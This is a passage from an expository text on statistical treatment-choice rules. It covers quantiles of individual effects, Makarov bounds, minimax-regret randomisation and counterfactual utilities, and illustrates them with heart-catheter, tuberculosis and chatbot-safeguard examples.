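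The gain can be larger when there are more than two outcomes. In the paper's example about family incomes, the largest possible share of families in the poorest fifth for three generations in a row falls from 20% to 11.25%, even though no record contains incomes from more than one generation.

The subtraction works only if the trial and the later records describe the same population, and if the message has the same effect on users who choose it as it would if the provider assigned it. The paper treats all the distributions as known exactly and leaves sampling error for later work. With real data, errors in the trial's totals would carry over into the results of the subtraction, and a provider with a small trial might not be able to tell whether the true lower limit was above zero.

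## Heart catheters for critically ill patients: allocating by a quantile of individual effects

Doctors sometimes thread a thin tube called a right heart catheter into a critically ill patient's pulmonary artery to help with diagnosis. The results can lead to life-saving treatment, but a controversial 1996 study by Connors and colleagues found that the procedure increased deaths on average. A hospital deciding who should get a catheter faces much the same choice as a provider deciding who should get a safeguard. Cui and Han, who based their job training decisions on the 25% quantile of individual effects, also applied their method to these patients.

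### What the choice of quantile means

The method sorts people into groups with the same covariates. A group gets the safeguard if the τ-quantile of its individual effects is at least zero, where τ is a fraction that the decision maker chooses, such as 25%:

safeguard on for group x if Q_τ(Y1 − Y0 | X = x) ≥ 0

Cui and Han propose this criterion because averages are sensitive to outliers. Suppose a safeguard raises the scores of 10 users in a group of 100 by 50 points each and lowers everyone else's by 5. The average effect is +0.5, so a provider that relies on averages would switch the safeguard on, leaving 90% of the group worse off. A provider using the median effect, which is −5, would leave it off.

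But suppose the 10 users lose 50 points each and the other 90 gain 5. The median is +5, so the second provider would switch the safeguard on, and would still do so if the 10 users lost 500 points each. The criterion depends on how many users lose, but not on how much they lose beyond the chosen quantile. A provider worried about those 10 users would need to set τ at 10% or lower.

Cui and Han call a low τ "prudent", because the safeguard is recommended only if it leaves nearly everyone no worse off, and a high τ "negligent", because gains for a few people are enough. Using the median amounts to a majority vote in which everyone votes for the safeguard unless it harms them. At τ = 25%, the safeguard needs about 75% of the vote. Cui and Han prove that, on a continuous scale, using the median gives as many people as possible the option that is better for them.

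### Yes-or-no outcomes

With yes-or-no outcomes, an individual effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. The τ-quantile is the smallest value at or below which at least a fraction τ of the effects lie. An effect of −1 means harm, so the quantile is negative exactly when the share harmed is at least τ. The criterion therefore caps the share harmed in each group separately.

This cap takes almost no account of benefits. At τ = 20%, a provider would reject a safeguard that helps 80% of a group and harms 20%, but accept one that harms 10% and helps nobody. In the second case the quantile is zero, and Cui and Han's rule switches the safeguard on at ties. Requiring a quantile above zero would avoid that result, but the provider would then reject a safeguard that helps 79% and harms nobody, because the quantile is positive only if more than 80% benefit.

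In the crisis-message trial, the share harmed is between 0 and 25%, so the message is certain to pass if τ is above 25%. If τ is between 0 and 25%, whether it passes depends on the coupling.

### Quantiles of outcomes instead of effects

A provider could avoid bounds by using the difference in quantiles, which it can estimate from a trial. Leqi and Kennedy proposed such a rule in 2021. Cui and Han object that the person at the 25% quantile with the treatment may not be the person at the 25% quantile without it, so choosing a low τ doesn't make the rule prudent.

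One of the paper's simulated populations shows how much the two criteria can differ. Outcomes are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 with the treatment, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 without it. The correlation between the two outcomes is 0.5.

| | 25% quantile | 75% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome with treatment | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Outcome without treatment | 0.98 | 5.02 |
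| Difference in quantiles | 0.35 | −2.35 |
| Quantile of individual effects | −2.78 | 0.78 |

The treatment makes about 65% of these people worse off. If officials judged it by the difference in quantiles, a supposedly prudent one who looks at the 25% quantile would approve it, while a supposedly negligent one who looks at the 75% quantile would not. The quantile of individual effects can't produce this reversal, because it never falls as τ rises.

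The difference in quantiles is still relevant to someone who cares how badly off the worst-off people end up, and not who gained or lost. That person could reasonably favour the treatment, because it narrows the spread of outcomes and so raises the low end of the distribution.

Fang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules*, take this approach further. They estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment for each kind of patient, then apply whichever criterion the decision maker prefers. The same estimates can be used for several criteria, none of which requires the joint distribution. They applied the method to data from 1,046 participants in an HIV trial that compared two drug combinations, ZDV+ddI and ZDV+ZAL. The outcome was the change in CD4 count, a measure of immune health.

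| What the rule aims to improve | Share given ZDV+ddI | Average change in CD4 count | Average change among worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 98% | 54.0 | −108.8 |
| Average of the worst quarter | 57.5% | 45.0 | −105.4 |
| A score that weighs losses above gains | 86% | 53.6 | −104.6 |

The choice of criterion clearly affects who gets which drugs, but it's less clear that aiming at the worst quarter helped them. The rule that did so improved their average by only 3.4, compared with a standard deviation of about 20 between repeated splits of the data, and it lowered the overall average by 9. The rule that weights losses more heavily than gains did better on both averages.

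Quantile criteria also work poorly with small samples. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026) study a decision maker who wants the highest possible quantile of outcomes. They prove that, under common trial designs, every rule has the same largest regret, even a rule that ignores the trial. For example, the median of a yes-or-no outcome is 1 if more than half of people do well and 0 if fewer than half do. If one option has a success rate just above 50% and the other just below it, no finite sample can reliably tell them apart, yet choosing the worse one counts as the largest possible loss.

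Their result concerns quantiles of outcomes, but quantiles of individual effects jump similarly when outcomes are yes or no. The quantile falls from 0 to −1 when the share harmed reaches τ. Cui and Han's guarantees apply only to large samples.

### How far the data pin down the quantile

The trial gives a range for the quantile of individual effects through the Makarov bounds. Write Q_u(Y1) for the u-quantile of outcomes with the safeguard and Q_u(Y0) for the one without it. For τ between 0 and 1, the limits are:

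L = the largest value of Q_u(Y1) − Q_{1+u−τ}(Y0), for u between 0 and τ

U = the smallest value of Q_u(Y1) − Q_{u−τ}(Y0), for u between τ and 1

Cui and Han's appendix uses q in place of τ on the right-hand side of these formulas, but it means the same thing.

To see why the lower limit holds on a continuous scale, choose any u between 0 and τ. A fraction u of users score below Q_u(Y1) with the safeguard, and a fraction τ − u score above Q_{1+u−τ}(Y0) without it. Together, these groups contain at most a fraction τ of users. Everyone else scores at least Q_u(Y1) with the safeguard and at most Q_{1+u−τ}(Y0) without it, so their individual effects, and therefore the τ-quantile of all individual effects, are at least Q_u(Y1) − Q_{1+u−τ}(Y0).

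The upper limit comes from comparing the sizes of two groups of users. A fraction u of users score at most Q_u(Y1) with the safeguard, and only a fraction u − τ score below Q_{u−τ}(Y0) without it. So at least a fraction τ of users are in the first group but not the second, and the safeguard's effect on each of them is at most Q_u(Y1) − Q_{u−τ}(Y0).

In the earlier example, a safeguard raises normally distributed scores by 0.2 standard deviations. The lower limit on the median effect is tightest at u = 25%. The 25% quantile with the safeguard is 0.2 − 0.674 = −0.474, and the 75% quantile without it is 0.674, so the median effect is at least −1.15. The same method gives an upper limit of 1.55. The lower quartile of effects is between −2.10 and 0.84.

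If the two outcomes are jointly normal, the median effect is exactly 0.2, whatever their correlation. The range of −1.15 to 1.55 is wide because it includes lopsided couplings, such as the one in which 8% of students gain a great deal and everyone else loses a little. The lower quartile is uncertain even without such couplings, because under joint normality it is positive only when the correlation is above about 0.96.

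Without assumptions about how users' scores with and without the safeguard are related, only a very large average effect can guarantee that the chosen quantile of individual effects is zero or more. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the safeguard must raise the average score by at least 1.35 standard deviations to guarantee this for the median, and by at least 2.3 for the lower quartile.

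### From a range to a decision

If L and U have the same sign, the decision is clear. Suppose instead that the range contains zero and the provider switches the safeguard on for the group with probability p. If the true quantile is U, the best decision is to switch it on, and the provider's regret is (1 − p)U. If the true quantile is L, the best decision is to leave it off, and the regret is −pL. Values between L and U give smaller regrets.

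Raising p reduces the regret at U and increases the regret at L. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal:

(1 − p)U = −pL, so p = U/(U − L)

The largest regret is then −LU/(U − L). For example, suppose the quantile lies between −2 and 6:

| Probability of switching on | Regret if quantile is −2 | Regret if quantile is 6 | Largest regret | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
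| 0 (maximin) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.75 (minimax regret) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Under maximin, the provider never switches the safeguard on when L is negative, however large U is. A provider that wants to minimise its largest regret but can't randomise should switch it on if U is greater than −L, so that the midpoint of the range is above zero. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) also bases its fixed rule on the midpoint. In this example the midpoint is 2, so the safeguard goes on and the largest regret is 2. Randomising can at most halve the largest regret, and it halves it only when the midpoint is exactly zero.

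In the normal example, the two quantiles lead to different decisions:

| Quantile of effects | Range, in standard deviations | Probability of switching on | Largest regret | Decision without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | −1.15 to 1.55 | 57.4% | 0.66 | On |
| Lower quartile | −2.10 to 0.84 | 28.5% | 0.60 | Off |

The crisis message does worse, because at τ = 10% its quantile is either −1 or 0, so U is zero and the formula gives a probability of zero. The message might help 5% of users and harm nobody, but even then the provider would have no regret about leaving it off, because this quantile is positive only if the message helps more than 90% of users. When the provider instead counted each user harmed as heavily as 1.3 users helped, the range was −2.5 to 5, and the same formula gave the message to two thirds of users.

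The formula also assumes that switching a safeguard on with probability p achieves p times its quantile. This makes sense if a single coin toss decides for the whole group, but not if the provider tosses a coin for each user, because quantiles don't scale in this way, as Guggenberger and colleagues note for quantiles of outcomes. Suppose a safeguard harms 30% of a group and helps the rest, and τ is 25%. If everyone gets the safeguard, the 25% quantile of the changes users experience is negative. If a random 75% of users get it, it harms only 22.5% of the group, so that quantile is no longer negative.

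### Where the regret approach comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the general theory of statistical decisions in the 1940s, and *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) attaches his name to maximin. Leonard Savage criticised maximin in 1951 as too pessimistic, and minimax regret is usually credited to him. In papers published between 2000 and 2007, the economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye worked out rules for choosing treatments when even unlimited data would leave a range of possible effects.

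Cui derived the formula U/(U − L) for average effects in studies where unrecorded differences between people leave even the average uncertain. Cui and Han then applied it to quantiles. Cui stresses that no rule is best by every standard. An optimist, a pessimist and someone who wants to limit regret can make different choices from the same bounds.

Cui also shows that dividing people into groups can make decisions worse. In one invented example, a treatment raises the success rate by 20 percentage points in each of two equal groups, but the data give only a range for the effect in each group. Both ranges contain zero, and one extends further below zero than above it. The fixed minimax-regret rule therefore withholds the treatment from that group, even though it would help. The rule correctly recommends treating everyone when it is applied to both groups together.

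The formula treats L and U as known, but a provider has to estimate them. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study problems with both sampling error and partial identification, such as a government extrapolating from trials in other countries. They prove that maximin then keeps the status quo whatever the data. If the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them randomise for some possible results. Two such rules can lead to quite different policies from the same data.

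Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the rule that randomises least often, because many policymakers would find it hard to randomise. A hospital would struggle to explain a coin toss to a patient's family. An online provider already randomises in every A/B test, so the objection to randomising is weaker there.

### How often the rules match the criterion

Three of the eight populations that Cui and Han simulated appeared in the discussion of job training. For the other five, the table shows how often each rule's decision matched the sign of the true 25% quantile of individual effects, with no assumption about dependence:

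| Population | Range for the quantile | Correct decision | Fixed rule | Randomised rule | Average effect | Difference in quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup 1 | −5.10 to −1.10 | Don't treat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| Subgroup 2 | −4.50 to −0.17 | Don't treat | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Subgroup 3 | −4.83 to 5.63 | Treat | 95% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Subgroup 5 | −3.10 to 0.90 | Don't treat | 100% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
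| Subgroup 8 | −8.50 to 7.75 | Treat | 32.5% | 48% | 4.5% | 100% |

The fixed rule does well when the midpoint of the range is on the same side of zero as the true quantile. In subgroup 8, which has very skewed outcomes, the midpoint is slightly negative although the true quantile is positive, so the fixed rule is usually wrong. The randomised rule does better there, at about half right, but it is right only 59% of the time in subgroup 3. Randomising limits the worst-case regret but often makes the typical decision less accurate.

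In subgroup 2, the treatment raises outcomes by 1 on average, but a quarter of people lose at least 2.09. Treating this group is right for someone who wants the highest average, but wrong under the prudent criterion. The simulation can't show which aim is better, so a score of 0% for the average effect doesn't mean that using it was a mistake.

Cui and Han's tables for the 75% quantile repeat the figures for the 25% quantile exactly. That must be an error, since the two quantiles have different ranges. In subgroup 2, for example, the range for the 75% quantile is entirely positive.

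### What the catheter data can support

The catheter data cover 5,735 patients in intensive care, of whom 2,184 had the procedure and 3,551 did not. The study was not a randomised trial, although Cui and Han describe it as one. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) reanalyses the same data and states that the catheter was not randomised. Both papers therefore have to assume that the recorded characteristics account for any relevant differences between patients who got a catheter and those who didn't.

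This matters because the bounds take the two marginal distributions as given. If doctors tended to use catheters on patients who were sicker in ways not recorded, the catheter would look more harmful than it is, and the true quantile could lie outside the bounds.

The two papers also adjust for different amounts of information. Cui and Han estimate outcomes from seven characteristics, including age, sex and the predicted chance of surviving for two months. Ben-Michael and colleagues use 66, including social and economic ones, even when the final rule depends on only a few of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the catheter raises the death rate within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. If their assumption holds, at least 4.5% of all patients would die within 30 days with the catheter but survive that long without it.

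Cui and Han measure the outcome as the number of days until death, up to 30. They show what their rules recommend for men of different ages and predicted chances of survival, holding other health conditions fixed. The rule based on the 75% quantile recommends the catheter more often than the rules based on the median and the 25% quantile, as it should. When they use the difference in quantiles instead, the decisions show no clear trend as the quantile level τ rises.

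Decisions based on the median effect are very similar to those based on the average effect. Cui and Han suggest using the median to check whether outliers are driving the average. That check is easier to pass here than it would be for earnings, because the outcome ranges only from 2 to 30 days, so nobody can gain or lose more than 28.

The upper end of the scale causes a different problem. Patients who survive for 30 days presumably all score 30, so the catheter has no effect on anyone who would survive either way. If 80% of a group would survive with the catheter and 85% without it, at most 20% can be harmed, because only patients who would die with the catheter can do worse with it. At most 15% can be helped. The 25% quantile and the median of the individual effects are therefore both zero under every coupling, and Cui and Han's rule gives the whole group a catheter even though the catheter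 raises the death rate by 5 percentage points.

### Weighing harm against forgone benefit

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid this result by putting a value on each kind of patient. They call their approach "asymmetric counterfactual utilities", because a death that the catheter causes can count for more than a death that it could have prevented. If the catheter itself costs nothing and each patient harmed counts as heavily as w patients helped, the best policy is to treat a group when:

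average gain ≥ (w − 1) × share harmed

This is the scoring method from the crisis-message example. The group in the previous example would not qualify for the catheter at w = 1 or above, because its average gain is negative.

The share harmed is known only to within a range, so they choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some benchmark. The choice of benchmark can decide the result. For the crisis message, which has an average gain of 5 points and harms between 0 and 25% of users, their rules give:

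| Benchmark | When to show the message |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets it | w up to 1.2 |
| The best decision for the true share harmed (minimax regret) | w up to 1.4 |
| Everybody gets it | any w |

Suppose two providers have the same data and both count harm twice as heavily as benefit. One currently shows the message to nobody, and the other shows it to everybody. If each compares its options with what it does now, neither will change. The minimax-regret rule doesn't depend on current practice, and under it neither provider would show the message at w = 2. All these rules are fixed, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave randomised ones to future work.

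With the catheter data, they varied w from 0.5 to 2. One simple policy uses only a patient's predicted chance of surviving for two months and whether the patient has asked not to be resuscitated. At w = 1, it gives catheters only to patients who have not made that request and whose predicted chance is below 50%. As w rises, the cutoff falls. When the benchmark is giving nobody a catheter, the policy eventually excludes everyone. The minimax-regret version changes less sharply.

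They also built policies from several clinical measurements and calculated the worst case for each kind of mistake:

| Policy | Most patients it could harm | Most patients it could fail to help |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter for almost nobody | almost none | 25% |
| Based on average effects (w = 1) | 6% | just over 18% |
| Catheter for almost everybody | 30% | almost none |

The policy based on average effects also has the lowest estimated death rate. The estimated rate is higher when almost nobody gets a catheter, and highest when almost everybody does. A hospital that weighs harm more heavily can reduce the number of patients its catheters might kill, but by these estimates more of its patients would die overall.

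## Three tuberculosis treatments: when the quantile criterion fails to rank

A provider often has more than two options, such as no filter, a mild one and a strict one. Any sensible way of choosing among them should be transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented medical example in which ranking treatments by how many patients gain and how many lose breaks this rule. Ranking them by the median individual effect also breaks it, because the median depends on the same count.

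### A circle of majorities

The patients have latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that causes no illness at first but can become active and kill. Doctors can leave them untreated or give them strong or weak antibiotics. The strong ones make every patient nauseous, and half don't complete the course and develop a highly resistant infection. The weak ones have no side effects but rarely work.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
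|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. TB that resists strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. TB that resists weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent TB | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics leave a patient worse off only if the patient would have latent TB without them and gets highly resistant TB with them. Half of all patients get highly resistant TB, but up to a sixth of all patients may get it when they would otherwise have died, and those patients are better off. So strong antibiotics harm between a third and a half of patients and help the rest. The same reasoning gives the ranges for the other two comparisons:

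| Comparison | Share better off with the first option | If outcomes are independent | If ranks are preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics or no treatment | 1/2 to 2/3 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| Weak or strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| No treatment or weak antibiotics | 2/3 to 5/6 | 25/36 | 2/3 |

Suppose a hospital changes treatment whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms. It starts with no treatment, adopts strong antibiotics after one trial and replaces them with weak ones after another. At least two thirds of its patients are now worse off than they would be with no treatment. If the hospital had tested the weak antibiotics first, it would never have adopted them.

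Sawant and Stensrud say the problem arises because the count ignores the size of each gain and loss. Saving a sixth of patients from death with strong antibiotics counts the same as sparing a sixth of patients with weak antibiotics, even though the weak antibiotics may spare them only side effects.

The median of individual effects is positive whenever more than half of patients gain. If outcomes are independent, the median effect is therefore positive for strong antibiotics compared with no treatment, for weak compared with strong, and for no treatment compared with weak. Cui and Han's criterion depends only on the sign of the median, so it amounts to a majority vote. Majority votes can produce cycles like this one, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

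### Knowing the dependence doesn't break the circle

The circle appears even under independence, when the joint distribution is fully known, so it isn't caused by the lack of a trial showing how the same patient would do on all three options. The example comes from a puzzle about dice. One die has five 4s and a 1, another has three 5s and three 2s, and a third has five 3s and a 6. The second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third.

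Positive dependence doesn't help either. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients do at least as well as sicker ones on every option. In the version below, with six representative patients, nobody's rank ever reverses:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Latent TB | Cured, with side effects | Cured, without side effects |
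| 2 | Latent TB | Cured, with side effects | Resists weak antibiotics |
| 2 | Latent TB | Resists strong antibiotics | Resists weak antibiotics |
| 1 | Death | Resists strong antibiotics | Resists weak antibiotics |

Each step around the circle helps four of the six and harms two. The circle therefore remains even under rank invariance, one of the strongest assumptions economists make about dependence. (The paper's appendix lists the patients in the third row as cured by weak antibiotics, which must be a misprint, because half of all patients would then be cured instead of a sixth.)

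Not knowing how users' outcomes under different options are related can even protect a provider from switching in a circle. Suppose it changes options only when the trials guarantee that more than half of users will gain, whatever that relationship is. By the Makarov bounds, there must then be some cutoff that more than half of users fail to exceed with the old option and more than half exceed with the new one. The new option therefore has the higher median outcome. Since every switch raises the median, the provider can never return to an option it has left. A circle is possible in the TB example because the guaranteed share is exactly half in two of the three comparisons.

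A lower quantile also rules out short circles. If a user's outcome changes along the circle, it must fall at least once before returning to its starting value. If every user's outcome changes, the shares harmed at each step add up to at least 100%, so in a circle of three steps, at least one step must harm a third of users or more. A provider that judges by the lower quartile, which allows less than 25% to be harmed, would refuse that step.

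But the provider could still cycle through a longer series of settings. Suppose there are five filter settings and five equal groups of users. Each change of setting raises four groups by one point and lowers the other by four points, with a different group losing each time. Every change harms only 20% of users, so the provider approves all five and returns to the original setting.

Sawant and Stensrud find something similar when they count harm to one patient as much as benefit to w patients. If w is above 2, neither antibiotic can replace the option before it, because at most two thirds of patients benefit from the switch. The hospital avoids the circle by keeping whatever treatment it already had, which is also a problem.

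### With two options, the default can decide

Reversing a change reverses the sign of every individual effect, so on a continuous scale the lower quartile of the effects of removing a safeguard is minus the upper quartile of the effects of adding it. If more than a quarter of users gain from the safeguard and more than a quarter lose, a prudent provider rejects both adding it and removing it.

If the safeguard raises normally distributed scores by 0.2 standard deviations and the two outcomes are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the individual effects have a lower quartile of −0.47 and an upper quartile of 0.87. A provider that judges by the lower quartile won't add the safeguard, because that quartile is below zero. It also won't remove the safeguard if it already has one, because the lower quartile of the effects of removal is −0.87. A provider that judges by the upper quartile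 would add the safeguard, then approve its removal, and could repeat this indefinitely.

Only the median gives consistent answers in both directions, and even that requires a continuous scale. With yes-or-no outcomes, ties cause further trouble. Here is what happens in the two crisis-message tables if τ is 20%:

| Table | Harmed by switching message on | Harmed by switching message off | Switch on? | Switch off? |
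|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-harm | 0% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| High-harm | 25% | 30% | No | No |

In the no-harm table, the message harms nobody, but the criterion also lets the provider take it away, because Cui and Han's rule allows changes when the quantile is zero.

Some people will think a default deserves this protection. Medicine has a standard of care, and Sawant and Stensrud define harm relative to it when there are several treatments. Patients may also have a stronger complaint about a harmful change than about a missed benefit. But a new chatbot has no established practice to protect, so its provider could get opposite answers from the same trial by calling the restricted mode either an addition to the product or the normal version.

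### When the dependence is unknown, the average returns

The circles come from lopsided effects, in which a few people gain or lose a lot and the rest move a little the other way. If outcomes are jointly normal, the median effect equals the average effect and no circle can arise. A provider that knows only the marginal distributions can't be sure that outcomes are jointly normal, so it has to work with Makarov bounds. Under Cui and Han's fixed minimax-regret rule, the provider switches the safeguard on if the midpoint of the range for the quantile is above zero.

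Suppose outcomes are normal with the same spread in both groups, and let m be the average effect in standard deviations. Write z(p) for the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. The limits on the τ-quantile of individual effects are then:

L = m − 2z(1 − τ/2)

U = m + 2z((1 + τ)/2)

The midpoint is above zero when:

m > z(1 − τ/2) − z((1 + τ)/2)

The right-hand side depends only on τ, so the rule turns into a minimum for the average effect:

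| Quantile of effects | Lower limit | Upper limit | Switch on if average effect exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | m − 3.29 | m + 0.25 | 1.52 |
| 25% | m − 2.30 | m + 0.64 | 0.83 |
| 50% | m − 1.35 | m + 1.35 | 0 |
| 75% | m − 0.64 | m + 2.30 | −0.83 |

At the median, a provider would make the same decisions by comparing two averages, and this doesn't require outcomes to be normally distributed. If the safeguard shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape, the average effect is always midway between the limits on the median effect.

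Using the lower quartile makes the decision more cautious but adds no information about who benefits. If a provider has the budget for only some groups and ranks them by the midpoint, the ranking will follow their average effects, provided the spread of outcomes is the same in every group. The threshold of 0.83 standard deviations is also very high. In the adjusted estimates, guardrails on the AI tutor in Turkey raised exam scores by 0.18 standard deviations and practice scores by 0.78. A school using the lower quartile would not add the guardrails on the basis of either result. If it already had them, it would keep them, because removing a safeguard also has to meet the threshold.

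The bar also penalises gradual improvement. Suppose a provider develops two new versions of a safeguard, each 0.5 standard deviations better than the last. Under this bar, the provider would reject each version as a replacement for its predecessor, but would accept the second as a direct replacement for the original because the total gain is 1 standard deviation.

If the provider knew the outcomes were jointly normal with a correlation of about 0.24, the lower quartile would give the same bar of 0.83. With a correlation of 0.9, the bar would be only 0.30. So the rule is much stricter than it needs to be if users who do well with a safeguard also tend to do well without it.

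When the spread of scores differs between groups, their order can change, but not for a very good reason. Suppose one group gains 10 points on average and has a standard deviation of 10 points, while another gains 15 and has a standard deviation of 20. At the lower quartile, the first group needs an average gain of 8.3 points and gets the safeguard, while the second needs 16.6 and doesn't get it. The second group's scores vary more, but nothing in the trial shows that the safeguard's effects on its members vary more too.

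The randomised rule also depends on the average effect, m. At the median, it switches the safeguard on with probability (m + 1.35)/2.70 when m is between −1.35 and 1.35. It would still have a 31% chance of switching on a safeguard that lowers outcomes by half a standard deviation on average.

The TB outcomes have no such regular shape, and the fixed rule's choice can depend on a single coupling. If the hospital scores the outcomes from 1 to 6, the median effect of replacing no treatment with strong antibiotics is +1 under every coupling except the most harmful one, where exactly half of patients are worse off and the median is −2. The midpoint of this range is −0.5, so the hospital stays with no treatment. If it scores the outcomes 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 instead, the range is −2 to 3, with a midpoint of 0.5, and the hospital switches to strong antibiotics.

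### Expected utility or individual harm

Sawant and Stensrud would give each outcome a value, called a utility, and choose the treatment with the highest average. Every treatment then has a single number, so no circle is possible. The difficulty is in choosing the utilities:

| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
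| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

All three sets of utilities preserve the order of the outcomes, but the first makes the treatments equal and the other two rank them in opposite orders. Sawant and Stensrud accept that suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three. A majority count avoids this argument over utilities because it needs only the order of the outcomes, but it ranks the treatments in a circle, which is a serious drawback.

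Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue more forcefully for the average. They call it "dangerously misguided" to base decisions on what would have happened under the other treatment. They are criticizing Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who would ideally treat only patients who need the treatment to recover. Mueller and Pearl consider it wasteful to treat somebody who would recover anyway, and harmful to treat somebody who would recover only without the treatment. Nobody can identify these patients in advance, so Mueller and Pearl judge a policy by the probabilities of benefit and harm.

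In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. With the available information, no policy would produce more recoveries than treating everyone. The trial is compatible with the treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients. If it harms 21%, it helps 49%. A doctor who assumes this worst case and gives harming a patient more than 2.33 times the weight of helping one would withhold the treatment, resulting in 28 fewer recoveries per 100 patients. Sarvet and Stensrud likewise conclude that when the outcome is death, policymakers who weigh individual harm will in general cause more people to die.

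Dawid and Senn also doubt that potential outcomes exist. They argue that unless the world is completely deterministic, there may be no fact about whether a particular patient would have recovered on the other treatment. And if doctors did know enough to predict both outcomes, the average effect among patients with the same known characteristics would equal each patient's individual effect, so maximizing expected utility would still lead to the right decision.

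The two sides disagree about whether recoveries are all that matters. If they are, the argument about recoveries is hard to answer. Mueller and Pearl, Jonathan Richens and colleagues, and Kallus all defend paying attention to individual harm. Kallus objects to treating a policy as a choice between two lotteries over outcomes, because this takes the policymaker's point of view rather than that of the people affected.

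With yes-or-no outcomes and two options, the dispute is about the weight w, since any value above 1 gives up some good outcomes to avoid causing bad ones. A provider can also use harm only to break ties between groups with the same average gain, which gives up no good outcomes.

### Defending counterfactual utilities

In 2025, Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil published an objection that Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) set out to answer in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. A player must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. Suppose that a life saved by choosing the safer game counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the other. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 1/7 probability that the player would survive the safer game but die in the other, and a 5/42 probability of the reverse.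 Halving the first figure gives 3/42, less than 5/42, so the player should choose the more dangerous game.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in court. Suppose 86% of defendants avoid rearrest if the judge demands cash bail and 83% do if released without it. Under independence, bail prevents rearrest for 14% and causes it for 12%. A judge might well give more weight to the harm the state causes. This shows that the utility isn't always absurd, but part of its appeal here surely comes from the burden bail places on defendants, which an ordinary utility can also count against bail.

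Their answer to the charge of intransitivity is more technical. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences satisfying a few axioms, including transitivity, are equivalent to maximising an expected utility. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences based on both actual and counterfactual outcomes satisfy the same axioms, provided that the description of a result includes what would have happened under every option. Preferences can become circular when someone discards that information and compares options two at a time, because the utility of an option then depends on which other options are available.

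Economists had already met this problem in regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. The theory supposes that people lose satisfaction when the option they turned down would have done better. This can explain why most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Ordinary expected utility can't explain both choices, because the second pair divides the chances in the first by four. Since regret depends on the other options available, the theory can also produce circular preferences. Koch and colleagues treat regret theory as a special case of their framework.

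Their proof answers the charge of incoherence, but somebody still has to choose what to compare each option with. One simple way to break the TB circle is to compare every treatment with the same reference. Counting patients helped minus patients harmed among the six representative patients gives:

| Reference | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
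| No treatment | 0 | +2 | −2 | Strong, none, weak |
| Strong antibiotics | −2 | 0 | +2 | Weak, strong, none |
| Weak antibiotics | +2 | −2 | 0 | None, weak, strong |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but every treatment comes first in one of them. The circle has turned into dependence on the default.

Gelman and Mikhaeil propose treating each person's potential outcomes as probabilities and averaging over them before comparing decisions. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to do this. Under mild conditions, each way also gives the same recommendations as some ordinary utility function, which removes the asymmetry between causing harm and failing to help.

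### Which losses a trial can evaluate

Coherent preferences are of limited use if no trial can show which option satisfies them. By Koch and Imai's theorem, mentioned at the start, a trial can do so only for additive losses. If d is the decision and y_k is the outcome under option k, these have the form:

loss(d; y) = sum over k of ω_k(d, y_k) + ϖ(y)

The term ϖ can combine the outcomes under different options in any way, but it can't depend on the decision. Additivity of the loss is both necessary and sufficient for a randomised trial to identify the difference in expected loss between any two policies. The trial identifies the expected loss of every individual policy only if the loss can also be written without ϖ.

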